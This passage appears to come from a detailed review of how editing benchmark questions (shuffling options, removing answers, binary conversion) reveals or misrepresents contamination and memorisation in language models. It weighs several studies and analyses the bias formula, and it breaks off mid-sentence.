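The solved examples get the same combination of edits as the question that follows them, to show what the new format requires. Without this, a lower score might only reflect a failure to follow the instructions. The exception is answer removal, which Chen and colleagues apply to a random half of the examples, because if every example had N as its answer, the model might simply repeat it.

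The models run at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness from their choice of words, so they always pick the most probable next token. Replies can be up to 1,000 tokens long, which leaves room for some working, though many newer models write much more before they answer. Each score is an average over five runs. The reported spread between runs was below one percentage point for every model and benchmark, and with the temperature at 0, most of it presumably comes from the random edits.

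In a summary for the general public, Chen and colleagues compare their method to testing a child, who knows something only if they can answer all the related questions correctly. Their scoring is more lenient, because a model that answers a question correctly in four of five runs gets 80% of the credit. The all-or-nothing scoring that Gardner and colleagues used for contrast sets is closer to that standard.

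### One question through three edits

The rules permit applying option shuffling, the distractor hint and then answer removal to the mineral question. The replacement option for answer removal comes from the earthquake question.

| Step | Instructions and options | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" | Choose an option. A: luster, B: mass, C: weight, D: hardness | A |
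| Option shuffling | Choose an option. A: weight, B: hardness, C: luster, D: mass | C |
| Distractor hint | Choose an option, or reply N if none is correct. A: weight, B: hardness, C: luster, D: mass | C |
| Answer removal | Choose an option, or reply N if none is correct. A: weight, B: hardness, C: buildings will be made safer, D: mass | N |

The question sentence is the same throughout. Luster is still correct after the first two edits, although its letter has changed, so these edits are answer-preserving and test robustness. The third edit is answer-changing and tests sensitivity, because the model now has to reject all four options. If the program had replaced "mass" instead of "luster", the gold answer would have stayed at C.

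A model might fail the final version because of the new order, because the hint confuses it, or because it chooses "hardness" when "luster" is missing. Identifying the cause would require testing the model on all four versions, but the Unbiased Evaluator uses only the last.

### The floating branch

Answer removal works well on the mineral question because the other three options are plainly wrong. It works less well on another question that Chen and colleagues use as an example, "Which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water?" After the edits, the options are:

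- I. Wood is light.
- II. parasitism
- III. Wood is magnetic.
- IV. Wood is porous.

The gold answer is N. "Parasitism" comes from another question and probably replaced "Wood is buoyant", an answer that appears with this question in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025).

A strict physics teacher might accept N, because whether something floats depends on its density rather than its weight, which is why a heavy log floats and a small pebble sinks. But people often say "light" when they mean "not dense", and in that sense the first option is correct. The fourth option is also defensible. The solid material in wood is denser than water, and a dry branch floats because of the air in its pores. This arguably explains more than "Wood is buoyant", which mostly repeats that wood floats.

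The word "best" causes the problem. The original question asks for the best of four explanations, so the others can be partly right. Once the best one is removed, the next best takes its place, and a model that chooses "Wood is light" is marked wrong even though it followed the question as written. Testers could avoid this by not applying answer removal to questions that ask for the best or most likely answer, just as Chen and colleagues exclude some wording from binary transformation.

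The example also breaks the published rules. It combines the hint, Roman numerals, answer removal and a distractor question ("What happens to a wooden log when it is burned?"), but the table of permitted combinations does not allow answer removal and the distractor question together. Either the program does not follow the table or the example did not come from the program's final version. If the program allows the combination, it would replace an option in about 22% of questions instead of 11%, by the same estimate as before.

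Forbidding it makes sense because the correct answer may be missing from the options. According to the prompt, the options go with one of the two questions, but without the correct answer the model has to match them to a question by topic. That is especially hard here because both questions are about wood.

Chen and colleagues expect answer removal and binary transformation to reduce the effect of ambiguous questions in benchmarks such as MMLU. Answer removal can do this if the program replaces a second correct option that the key marks as wrong. But if it replaces the option that the key marks as correct, the second correct option remains and the new gold answer, N, is wrong. Binary transformation has a similar problem because the key labels the second correct option false. Most of the faulty law questions that Gema and colleagues found have a second correct option.

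### What the human check covered

Chen and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 edited questions, with 300 from MMLU and 100 each from ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. Nine people with at least a bachelor's degree, in three groups of three, judged whether the answers were correct. On average they accepted 99.9% of the answers for MMLU, 99.3% for ARC-Challenge and 99.7% for GSM8K. If each group gave one verdict on every question, they rejected four answers in 1,500 verdicts.

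The result for MMLU is too good to measure whether the answers are true. At the error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, about 19 questions in a sample of 300 would be faulty. Some edits may remove a fault by chance, but they are unlikely to remove all 19. The checkers more likely confirmed that the program had carried over the original answer key correctly. People without training in law or medicine would struggle to do more on many MMLU questions.

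The check is good evidence that the bookkeeping is correct, but it provides less evidence about answer removal. By the estimate above, only 11 to 22 of the 100 ARC-Challenge questions would have had an option replaced, and some of those would still have included the correct option. The check could easily have missed a problem that affects one in ten such questions.

The checkers also saw the proposed answer before they judged it. Someone who sees N next to the question about the branch may agree that none of the options is quite right, but might have chosen "Wood is light" without seeing the N. A stronger test would ask people to answer the edited questions themselves, as Gardner and colleagues did for their contrast sets. This would show whether their answers match the key and how much harder the edits make the questions for people.

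### Edits that need no writer

BOAT edits questions with a program rather than a language model. The program takes the options, distractor questions and replacement options from the benchmark and the instructions from a fixed list, so it only has to rearrange them or change a number. The edits therefore take little compute, and anyone who uses the same random draws will get the same questions. Using a program also avoids the risk that a language model would change the questions' meaning or phrase them in a way that gives it an advantage.

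The drawback is that the multiple-choice edits never change what a question asks. A model that has memorised "luster" as the answer to the mineral question could pass every edit that applies by finding the word wherever it has moved and replying N when it is missing. The edits can expose a model that has memorised the letter of an answer but may miss one that has memorised the answer itself.

The edits don't suit essays and programming tasks, which have no options to shuffle and often no single result to change. Even in multiple-choice tests, options that refer to each other cause problems. "Both A and B" becomes wrong when shuffling puts different options under A and B. If the correct option is "none of the above", the hint gives the model a second way to express that answer. Chen and colleagues mention no exception for such options.

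Rules can do more when the questions are more uniform. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for research on the inner workings of language models, includes a task made up of simple questions about colours, such as "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" These all follow one template, so a program can replace the salmon with a banana, or pink with yellow, and still determine the correct answer. AI2 (2018), which released ARC, took the ARC questions from a variety of sources, and they share no such template. *MIB* therefore includes only edits to their format, such as moving the correct answer to another position. To change what an ARC question asks, a person or a language model has to write the new version, and somebody has to work out its answer.

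## Why scores fall: harder questions, fragile understanding or memorised answers

Chen and colleagues compared seven models from the GPT-4o generation, which newer models have since overtaken. All seven lost points on the edited questions, which the researchers read as strong evidence of contamination. But a model can also lose points because the edits made the questions harder, or because its understanding of them was too fragile to carry over to a new format.

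### Scores before and after the edits

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on the original questions and then on the edited ones.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 → 89.4 | 83.5 → 68.8 | 96.2 → 86.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.5 → 89.7 | 84.1 → 71.8 | 97.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.7 → 88.2 | 86.2 → 73.6 | 97.9 → 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 → 85.7 | 84.1 → 69.6 | 98.4 → 88.9 |
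| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0 → 81.2 | 80.7 → 61.9 | 96.0 → 83.0 |
| Yi1.5-34B | 93.9 → 71.8 | 77.7 → 56.7 | 92.0 → 69.6 |
| Mistral Large | 94.9 → 81.9 | 82.4 → 61.6 | 97.7 → 90.0 |

The edits widened the gap between the best and worst models on ARC-Challenge from 2.6 points to 18. Mistral Large dropped from third place to fifth, and GPT-4o rose from fourth to second. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B fell from first to fourth, but this is weaker evidence of a real difference because the top four edited scores were within 1.4 points of each other and repeated runs of one model varied by up to 0.9. GPT-4o lost more than GPT-4-Turbo on MMLU and GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suspect that designing GPT-4o for several kinds of input weakened it on text, but they did not test this.

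For four of the models, Chen and colleagues also counted the ARC-Challenge questions that a model answered correctly before editing and wrongly after. The share was 9% for Qwen2.5-72B, 13% for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, and 24% for Yi1.5-34B. They find these shares striking and suggest contamination and limited ability as causes. But the shares follow almost entirely from the accuracy scores. If a model's accuracy falls from 94% to 86%, it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 8% of the questions. A share of 9% adds only that it went from wrong to right on about 1%.

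When Chen and colleagues tested single edits on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, binary transformation lowered the score most. Option shuffling and label replacement lowered it slightly. They call this slight loss strong evidence of potential contamination, presumably because a model that understands the question should still answer correctly after such simple edits.

In the older Qwen1.5 family, the larger models scored above 90% on the original questions, which left little room to improve. Their scores on the edited questions kept rising from 32 billion to 110 billion parameters, so the gap between the two scores narrowed.

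### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should happen when other people, or other questions, go through the same edits.

| Cause of the lost points | People answering the edited questions | The model on questions it has never seen |
|---|---|---|
| The edits make the questions harder | lose points too | loses as much as on seen ones |
| The model's understanding is fragile | lose few points or none | loses as much as on seen ones |
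| The model memorised the originals | lose few points or none | loses less than on seen ones |

Several causes probably operate together. Chen and colleagues have no results for either column. Their human checkers judged proposed answers instead of answering the questions, and all three benchmarks were public long before the developers trained these models.

The wrong answers would also help show whether a model had memorised the original answer. A model that has memorised a letter or a result should keep giving it after an edit makes it wrong, more often than it gives other wrong answers. Harder questions alone should not produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues do not break down the errors in this way.

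### How much harder the edited questions are

Some of the added difficulty can be calculated. Suppose a model judges a single option correctly 95% of the time. After binary transformation it has to judge all four options correctly, and if its errors are independent, the chance of that is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

So a score of 95% becomes 81% even though the model's accuracy on single judgements is unchanged. To score 95% on whole questions, it would need to get 98.7% of the single judgements right. These figures assume that the errors are fully independent, which is unlikely, since a model that can identify the right option can usually reject the others. The score would stay at 95% if all the errors fell on the same questions, and would be 80% if no two did.

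This has a limited effect on the overall score, because binary transformation affects only about a tenth of the questions. A loss of 14 points on a tenth of the questions lowers the overall score by 1.4 points. Even a model that failed every such question would lose at most about 10 points. For GPT-4o on MMLU the limit is 8.4 points, a tenth of its original score, so at least 6 of the 15 points it lost must come from other edits. For Yi1.5-34B on ARC-Challenge, other edits must account for at least 12 of the 22 points lost.

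The option to reply that no answer is correct also makes guessing harder. A fifth possible reply lowers the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to 20%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is

k + (1 − k) · g

If GPT-4o has a 25% chance of guessing correctly when it doesn't know the answer (g = 0.25), its 83.5% score on MMLU corresponds to knowing 78% of the answers (k = 0.78). Lowering g to 0.20 reduces the score to 82.4%. Roughly half of the questions include the extra answer option, so it lowers the overall score by about half a point.

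Guessing rates cannot explain the losses on GSM8K. The original problems require a number, which a model will almost never guess correctly. Guessing has an even chance of success on a true/false version and one chance in four on a version with four options, yet the models lost between 8 and 22 points on the converted problems. These problems may be harder in other ways, for instance because a model has to solve the problem and then compare its result with a proposed one.

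None of this measures the effect of distractors or the confusion that several simultaneous edits may cause. That would require testing people.

### New questions in an old style

Testers can check for memorisation without editing questions, by writing new ones that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, producing a set called GSM1k. Annotators at the company Scale AI wrote new word problems without help from a language model, working from three GSM8K examples at a time and aiming for a set number of solution steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then cut these to 1,205 so that the answers were about as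 large as those in GSM8K.

The researchers put much of their effort into showing that the two sets are equally hard. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new problems may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, which the researchers assumed had not been trained on GSM8K data, each did about equally well on both sets, but these models are so weak at arithmetic that this is only a rough check.

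Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, lost points at almost every size, but the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing. Even models that lost points could often solve problems they had not been trained on. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

These results make contamination an unlikely explanation for most of the points the leading models lost on GSM8K under Chen and colleagues' edits. If GPT-4 could solve new problems about as well as old ones, its score on the old ones did not depend much on memory, so edits that disrupt memory should have lowered that score only slightly. But GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost 8 to 10 points. The comparison is between model families rather than identical versions, so it is not conclusive. Still, the simplest explanation is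 that the edited format itself caused most of the loss, either by making the problems harder or by exposing fragile understanding.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether contamination explained the losses on their own problems. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, assuming that training on a text raises this probability. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest losses, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability and lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also inflate a score indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version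 of a model does best on the benchmark.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applies the same idea to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its new questions passed four tests of whether they could be told apart from the old ones, and a comparison of 20 models found inflated scores among both open and closed models. MMLU-CF is a rebuilt version of MMLU from which the developers removed likely contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models score lower on MMLU-CF and that their ranking changes. These differences are evidence of memorisation only to the extent that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

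Comparing average scores on two tests gives false alarms about contamination when the tests differ in difficulty. *ConStat* (2024) demonstrates this by making the original test slightly easier, after which a simple comparison of averages wrongly flags models as contaminated. It proposes using reference models' scores on both tests to estimate the expected drop, and treating a model as suspicious only if its score drops further. By this standard, a 13-point loss on edited MMLU questions can't be interpreted without knowing how much a comparable clean model loses.

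### Direct signs of memory in recent models

Some newer models have almost certainly memorised test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. It even reproduced a spelling mistake from one programming task.

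The researchers recovered 80.1% of GSM8K, 6.9% of MMLU and 2.7% of ARC-Challenge from ERNIE, counting only complete matches of question, options and answer. From DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base they recovered 0.8% of GSM8K and almost nothing of the other two. When they marked every recovered problem as wrong, ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% is a lower bound on the model's ability, since it could presumably solve many of those problems without having seen them.

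Contamination thus varies greatly between models, and between benchmarks for the same model, so researchers have to check case by case whether it explains a drop in scores. The low figure for ARC-Challenge doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may select a memorised answer even when it can't reproduce the text of the question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports on two studies of agents that write software. In one, testers changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar tasks. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are as ambiguous as those Chen and colleagues reported, because the modified tasks might be harder than the originals.

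The other study provides better evidence because it looks at which mistakes the model makes. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When they edited a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule. Added difficulty would not produce that mistake. In the repeat, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor on 1. An automatic judge counted these cases, and some are doubtful. In one, the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test requires for a Bach-style chorale, but it could have learned the usual ranges from music textbooks.

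### Models contaminated on purpose

Researchers can also train a model on test questions themselves and observe the effect.

Training on test questions can raise scores enormously. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small T5 models that beat the best models on a well-known leaderboard after being trained directly on public test sets. They scored over 99% on GSM8K when it was part of their training and less than 2% when it was not. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a more realistic setting, with three copies of six mathematics and science tests mixed into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained only on clean examples. Another version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. *Gaperon* (2025) reports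 smaller gains than expected from adding test questions late in the training of an English-French model, perhaps because the rest of the data kept the model from fitting the tests too closely.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorise in controlled steps. They inserted 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data and held back 950. They then trained otherwise identical models at different values of α, a setting from 0 to 1 that rewards confident predictions of the training text more strongly as it rises. Accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α for all six model types on all five benchmarks. Over the full range of α, the average gain was about 21 points for the largest model and 10 for the smallest. Accuracy on the held-back questions hardly moved, so memorisation neither improved nor damaged the models' ability to answer questions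 they had not seen.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful experiment for judging edits, in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch and inserted test questions into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, assigning questions to these counts at random. Random assignment makes seen and unseen questions equally hard on average, so they did not need to match them by hand as Zhang and colleagues did.

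One of the tests was WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank with one of two words, as in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too large." Every question has a slightly different twin with the opposite answer. Changing "large" to "small" would produce a twin of this one. Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair, then tested the models on the other. The models did worse on these twins than on questions that were new to them. They also did worse on seen questions presented in a different format than on unseen ones. When questions were inserted as multiple choice and tested as fill-in-the-blank, accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

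This confirms that memorisation can cause a drop after an edit. A model that has memorised "trophy" may repeat it when the answer has become "suitcase". The results also show that a contaminated model can score below its true ability on edited questions, so the drop can overstate how much memorisation raised the original score. The models were small by commercial standards, and the format effect appeared on one benchmark.

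Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise a text after fewer repetitions, which agrees with Zhang and Emami. If the edits lowered scores mainly by removing memorised answers, the larger Qwen1.5 models should have lost more, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This is only weak evidence against memorisation as the main cause, because larger models are also better at working out the answer to an edited question, which could outweigh their greater memorisation.

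A comparison with clean models can rule out harder questions as the explanation for a fall in scores, because harder questions alone would lower the scores of clean and contaminated models alike. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tests models that read images as well as text. On the edited questions, clean models outscored models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated, and the contaminated models' scores fell further the more heavily they had been contaminated.

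### Whether edits defeat memorisation

If edits remove the advantage of having seen a test, a contaminated model should score no higher on the edited version than it would have before contamination. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, checked this for 20 ways of updating a benchmark. They kept the 10 of 14 models that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks. They then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. The mild version mixed the test questions into 20,000 other examples, and the intensive version used three passes over the test questions alone.

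They point out that a drop in accuracy is uninformative if nobody knows how the model scored before contamination. Matching averages can mislead as well. A model that gets questions 1 and 2 right before an update and questions 4 and 5 right afterwards has the same score both times, but the updated test may be measuring something else. They therefore compare results question by question. Let M be the clean model, M⁺ the same model after training on the test, D the original test and D′ the edited one. R is the list of right and wrong answers, and H is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

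fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M⁺, D′))

Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the edit. Resistance is high if training on the original test does not change the results on the edited one. Replacing GSM8K with a history exam would give high resistance and low fidelity, so a good edit needs both. The averages for MMLU under intensive contamination show the conflict:

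| Change to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Shuffle the options | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Combine six kinds of edit | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write a new question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Small edits to test questions do little to reduce the effect of contamination. Training on the test changed the results on 14.8% of the unedited questions and 13.2% of the shuffled ones. Entirely new questions resist contamination well but measure something different. One replaced a question about the products of mixing hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide with a much harder one comparing that reaction with other neutralisation reactions.

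No single meaning-preserving edit was significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged on all five benchmarks. Which edits work depends on the benchmark. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96 on RepliQA, a reading test about invented people and events, but only from 0.852 to 0.855 on MMLU. Sun and colleagues did not test label replacement, answer removal or binary transformation, so these parts of BOAT may do better. Their measure of resistance is also somewhat strict, because training on a benchmark can teach a model the subject or the format as well as the individual answers.

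Their shuffling figures undercut the claim that a slight loss after shuffling indicates contamination. Reordering the options alone changed the result on 15% of ARC-Challenge questions and 19% of MMLU questions, in models that showed no sign of having seen either test. These changes go in both directions and may largely cancel out, but with so many of them, a small net loss can arise by chance or from the models favouring certain answer positions, even if the models have memorised no answers.

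### Shortcuts that look like memory

Memorisation is also a tempting explanation when scores fail to fall. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the sentence pairs in MNLI, the logical-inference benchmark. Many of the damaged questions make little sense to a human reader. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

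kept share = 100 · (edited score − chance) / (original score − chance)

The seven large models that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, a similar test whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept between 14% and 29%. MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised its questions. Or the remaining words may contain clues like those in SNLI. For example, a second sentence containing "not" or "never" often contradicts the first.

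The researchers searched a public collection of text that closely matches the training data of two of the models. It contained the first sentence of about 72% of the questions in one part of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI, and the models were less robust on ANLI. Within each test, the researchers also compared questions whose first sentence was in the collection with those whose first sentence was not. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and these differences went in both directions.

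To rule out memory, the researchers built 368 new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the other questions. The models were therefore using clues in the wording, even in questions they could not have seen.

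Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that most of the new questions had only one human annotator and that the questions without clues were also longer. They also could not rule out that the models companies run on their own servers had memorised MNLI itself. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about inferring contamination from a benchmark's age or fame.

It also reports that damaged questions lowered some models' scores by pushing them towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same reply to 87% of the MNLI questions without nouns, up from 52% on the originals. The model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after correction for this constant preference. Models may likewise lose some points on edited questions because they shift towards a favourite reply, such as "no option is correct", rather than because they have lost the information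 needed to answer.

### The comparison that would identify memorisation

To find out how much memorisation contributes to a drop, testers need to apply the same edits to questions the model has seen and to equally hard questions it hasn't. The part of the drop due to memory is then

extra loss = (seen original − seen edited) − (unseen original − unseen edited)

where each term is an accuracy. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 83% on seen questions and from 90% to 82% on unseen ones. It loses 12 points on the seen questions and 8 on the unseen ones. The extra loss of 4 points is the sign of memorisation, and the other 8 come from harder questions or fragile understanding. If people lose 5 points on the same edits, difficulty probably accounts for much of the 8, though people and models do not always find the same things hard.

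The formula doesn't detect memorisation that still helps the model after the edit. Suppose shuffling lowers the score from 95% to 94% on seen questions and from 90% to 89% on unseen ones. The extra loss is zero, but the model still scores 5 points higher on the questions it has seen. Testers should therefore also compare the scores on seen and unseen questions before the edit, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

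Suitable unseen questions are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Random insertion solves this problem for models that researchers train themselves. The *Hubble* models are public and had MMLU questions inserted into their training data, so anyone could use Chen and colleagues' edits to test them on questions inserted 0, 1 or 256 times. However, the best uncontaminated *Hubble* model scores only about 54% on MMLU, and stronger models may be better at solving an edited question when memory no longer helps.

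## Bias in the test itself, and in questions rewritten by a model

When Chen and colleagues edited the MMLU questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 83.5% to 68.8%. This drop alone doesn't establish that the lower score is a better estimate of the model's true ability. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how editing a test changes its bias. They also argue against using a language model to edit the questions, because it may write questions that favor it.

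### How an edit changes the bias

Evaluation bias is the difference between the score a test is expected to give and the model's true ability:

ε = E[φ̂] − φ

Here φ is the true ability, φ̂ is the score, and E is the average over repeated testing. If a model can solve 75% of all questions of some kind but averages 83% on the test, the bias is +8 percentage points. Contamination raises the bias. Wrong gold answers usually lower it for strong models, because their correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

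Proposition 3.1 in the work of Chen and colleagues compares the original test with an edited one, whose score is φ̂′. The bias of the edited test is

ε′ = E[φ̂′] − φ

Subtracting and adding the original test's expected score gives

ε′ = (E[φ̂′] − E[φ̂]) + (E[φ̂] − φ) = Δ + ε

so the new bias is the old bias plus Δ, the change in the expected score. A test can overrate one model and underrate another, and the two errors would cancel in a plain average. The next step therefore squares the bias before averaging, here over several models:

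E[ε′²] = E[ε²] + 2E[εΔ] + E[Δ²]

The middle part depends on whether the edits shift the right models. Covariance measures this. It is negative if the edits lower the scores of the most overrated models by more than those of the others, and positive if they do the opposite:

Cov(ε, Δ) = E[εΔ] − E[ε]E[Δ]

Solving this for E[εΔ] and substituting gives the proposition:

E[ε′²] = E[ε²] + 2Cov(ε, Δ) + 2E[ε]E[Δ] + E[Δ²]

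Chen and colleagues call E[ε²] the original term and 2Cov(ε, Δ) the related term. The remaining two parts together make up the independent term.

### A worked example

Suppose a test's scores are 10 points too high for model A, 2 points too high for model B, and correct for model C. The mean squared bias is (100 + 4 + 0)/3 = 34.7. The tester then edits the questions, which lowers A's score by 8 points and B's by 2, and leaves C's unchanged.

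The average bias was 4 and the average shift is −3.33. The products of bias and shift are −80, −4 and 0, which average −28. The covariance is −28 − 4 × (−3.33) = −14.7, so the related term is −29.3. The independent term is 2 × 4 × (−3.33) + (64 + 4 + 0)/3 = −4.0. The three terms add up to 1.3, which matches the mean square of the remaining biases of 2, 0 and 0.

The table compares this with two other edits that lower the average score by the same 3.3 points.

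| Shifts for A, B and C | Biases afterwards | Original term | Related term | Independent term | Mean squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8, −2, 0 | +2, 0, 0 | 34.7 | −29.3 | −4.0 | 1.3 |
| −3.3 for each | +6.7, −1.3, −3.3 | 34.7 | 0 | −15.6 | 19.1 |
| 0, −2, −8 | +10, 0, −8 | 34.7 | +24.0 | −4.0 | 54.7 |

If models A, B and C all have a true ability of 70%, their original scores are 80%, 72% and 70%. The targeted edits change these to 72%, 70% and 70%. The uniform shift leaves the gaps between the models unchanged, so it does not help a tester compare them. The badly aimed edits widen the gap between A and C from 10 points to 18, though the two are equally able.

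Chen and colleagues conclude that any bias a new test introduces should ideally counteract the bias of the old one. The example supports this, but it also shows that "independent" is a poor name. They describe the independent term as bias inherent to the new method, yet it contains E[ε], the average bias of the original test. In the second row, the whole improvement comes from this term, because the shift cancels most of the original average bias. A more natural grouping is

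E[ε′²] = (E[ε] + E[Δ])² + Var(ε + Δ)

where the first part is how far the edited test overrates or underrates the models on average, and the variance is how unequally it treats them.

### What the formula leaves open

The proposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any edit, even one that replaces MMLU with an unrelated test. It therefore can't be evidence that one way of editing is better than another.

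The definitions are also incomplete. For one model and one test, ε and Δ are single numbers, so their covariance is zero. The related term needs something to vary, such as the model or the subject of the questions, and Chen and colleagues don't specify what.

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows φ. Testers can estimate Δ, the change in the score, but they can't calculate the original term or the related term. They can only work out how large the original bias must have been for the edits to help. The edited score is closer to the truth only if the original score was too high by more than half the drop. GPT-4o lost 14.7 points on MMLU, so its original score must have been more than 7.35 points too high for the edited score to be closer. If the original was only 5 points too high, the edited score is 9.7 points too low.

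The same calculation works for all seven models in the main comparison. Their drops on MMLU average 16.4 points, and the mean squared drop is 280. If the original test overrated every model by the same amount, the edits reduced the mean squared bias only if that amount was more than 280/(2 × 16.4), or about 8.6 points. The average overrating needed is lower if the models that lost the most were also the most overrated.

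GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored between 7.6 and 10.2 points lower on the edited GSM8K questions than on the originals. For the edited scores to be at least as accurate as the original ones, the original scores would have to be too high by at least half the drop, which is between 3.8 and 5.1 points. But Zhang and colleagues found that the leading GPT and Gemini models did about as well on newly written problems of the same kind. If ability means solving new word problems, the edited scores of these models are probably further from the truth than the original ones.

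A defender of the edits could reply that ability should mean more than this, and that a model which really understands a problem can also recognise its answer in a true/false or multiple-choice format. By that standard, the original scores may well be much too high. The same test can be unbiased for one ability and biased for another, and the definition of bias can't settle which ability to measure because it takes φ as given.

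"Unbiased" in the name of the Unbiased Evaluator describes an aim. Chen and colleagues designed answer removal and binary transformation to reduce the related term by making ambiguous questions less harmful, but they don't measure whether it shrank. Comparing deliberately contaminated models with clean ones would partly test this.

### Letting a model rewrite the questions

BOAT uses a program to edit test questions. The main alternative is to have a language model rewrite them, which Chen and colleagues call "Agents-as-an-Evaluator". A model can rephrase a question or invent a plausible new option, which a simple program can't.

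Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, use two copies of GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite test questions. The first writes a new version of a question, and the second compares it with the original and sends it back if it no longer tests the same thing. The first copy can paraphrase the question or the options, add irrelevant context, or add a fifth, incorrect option. A program can also shuffle the options.

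GPT-4-Turbo, which rewrote the questions, was also one of the six models tested. Its MMLU score fell from 84.4% to 68.9%, the largest drop of the six, though it still ranked first. The drop doesn't suggest that GPT-4-Turbo benefited from answering its own questions, but it isn't evidence against a benefit either. Its score started highest and so had the furthest to fall, and because only one model rewrote the questions, we can't tell how GPT-4-Turbo would have scored on another model's version.

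Thirty people checked 1,800 of the rewritten questions and judged 94% equivalent to the originals and 97% of the answers still correct. Weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini Pro, often changed the meaning when they rewrote questions, and GPT-4-Turbo, used as the checker, didn't reliably detect the changes. Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on 30 new reasoning questions, where GPT-4 scored 60% both before and after rewriting. They take this as a sign that the drops on public benchmarks come from memorisation, but on 30 questions a 15-point drop would be only four or five answers.

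*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went further and had models write new problems and their answers. For each mathematics problem, an "Inquiry" agent produces up to nine variants and a "Judge" agent checks them. Some variants rephrase the problem, remove a necessary condition or add an irrelevant one. Others change the numbers, ask about an intermediate step or redefine a concept, for example by giving a new formula for the area of a triangle. A "Reference" agent supplies the new answer where the original doesn't provide one. A model counts as having mastered a problem only if it passes all nine.

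By this standard, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.4% to 67.1%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that current tests overestimate the mathematical ability of language models by 30% to 40%. The scoring rule could explain much of this. If a model passes each variant 95.4% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all nine with probability

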